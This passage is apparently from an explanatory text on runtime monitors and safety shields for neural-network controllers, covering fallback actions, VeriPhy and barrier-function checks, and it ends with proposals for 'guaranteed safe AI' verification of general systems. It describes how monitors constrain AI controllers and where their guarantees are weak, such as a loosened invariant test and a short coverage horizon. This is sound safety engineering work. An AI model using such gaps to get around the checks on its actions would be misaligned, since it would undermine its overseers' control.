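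When an action fails the controller monitor, other software has to replace it. VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues published in 2018, substitutes a fixed fallback action. It also addresses several of the software problems above. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, VeriPhy translates the monitor into interval arithmetic, which accounts for rounding, and then into machine code, with proofs for these translations. A separate program, itself proved correct, checks the safety proofs from KeYmaera X. The developers tested the resulting code on a small ground robot and in a simulator.

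Justified Speculative Control, the shield from the highway study, selects the permitted action that the network scores highest. In the runs behind a hard-braking car, neither the shield nor the fallback version allowed a crash, and both raised the average driving score from 5.44 to 16.47. The car idled in 6.3 per cent of the steps with the shield and in none with the fallback version.

These results are not complete proofs. Prebet and colleagues used a Python version of VeriPhy, which lacks the original's guarantees for the machine code. They also had to weaken the shield's test of the model. Justified Speculative Control normally checks actions only while the environment behaves as the model predicts, because the safety proof covers only that case. The simulator deviated from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most states. They therefore tested only whether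 the state was inside the invariant, and widened the speed limits for that test.

Unlike a proof in advance, monitoring does not depend on the network, so it works for networks that are too large to verify or have failed verification, and it still works after the network is retrained. But the car has to run the monitor and measure every quantity in its formula, and the ride may be less comfortable or less efficient each time the monitor replaces an action. A network that passes verification can run without a monitor, and verification finds mistakes before anyone drives the car.

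The main requirement is a safe fallback, because a monitor can only reject an action and the machine still has to do something. For the following car, the fallback is full braking, which the envelope permits in every state of the invariant, so the induction remains valid whenever the fallback replaces the network. For the dosing controller, it is a dose of zero. An aircraft on a collision course has no single action that is always safe, because climbing, descending and staying level can each be wrong. A shield can choose a different action each time, but finding one is harder when the network returns a number from a continuous range.

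Barrier functions can also be checked at run time. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues verifies a neural barrier function only in the region that the machine could reach next. If a sufficiently fine grid has 100 points per variable, checking the whole state space of a six-variable system takes a trillion points, while checking a single trajectory takes about 100. The real saving is smaller, because the trajectory is not known in advance and the monitor has to check every state the machine might reach.

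If the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds to take effect, each check must also finish within ε seconds and cover the next 2ε + h seconds. The 2ε term is there because one interval passes during the calculation and another before the next result arrives. With ε = 0.1 and a car that needs 4 seconds to stop closing the gap ahead, each check must cover 4.2 seconds. The monitor does not need access to the controller, but its guarantee covers only this short horizon, so this method also needs a fallback.

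### Proposals for general AI systems

Some researchers want to extend such guarantees to general AI systems, an approach called "guaranteed safe AI". They would combine a model of the world, a specification of the harm to avoid, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. Supporters argue that tests miss rare situations, as the highway and airship experiments show on a small scale, and that a simple checker can confirm a proof even when a powerful AI system wrote it. KeYmaera X already checks proofs by GPT-5 in this way. The main objection is that no adequate model or specification exists. Two equations describe the car that follows another, and safety means p > 0, but for an assistant that writes software or advises people, nobody has equations for how the world responds or a formula for harm. The objection is weaker when a general system operates a machine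 that engineers understand, because a monitor could then check the system's commands against an existing envelope.
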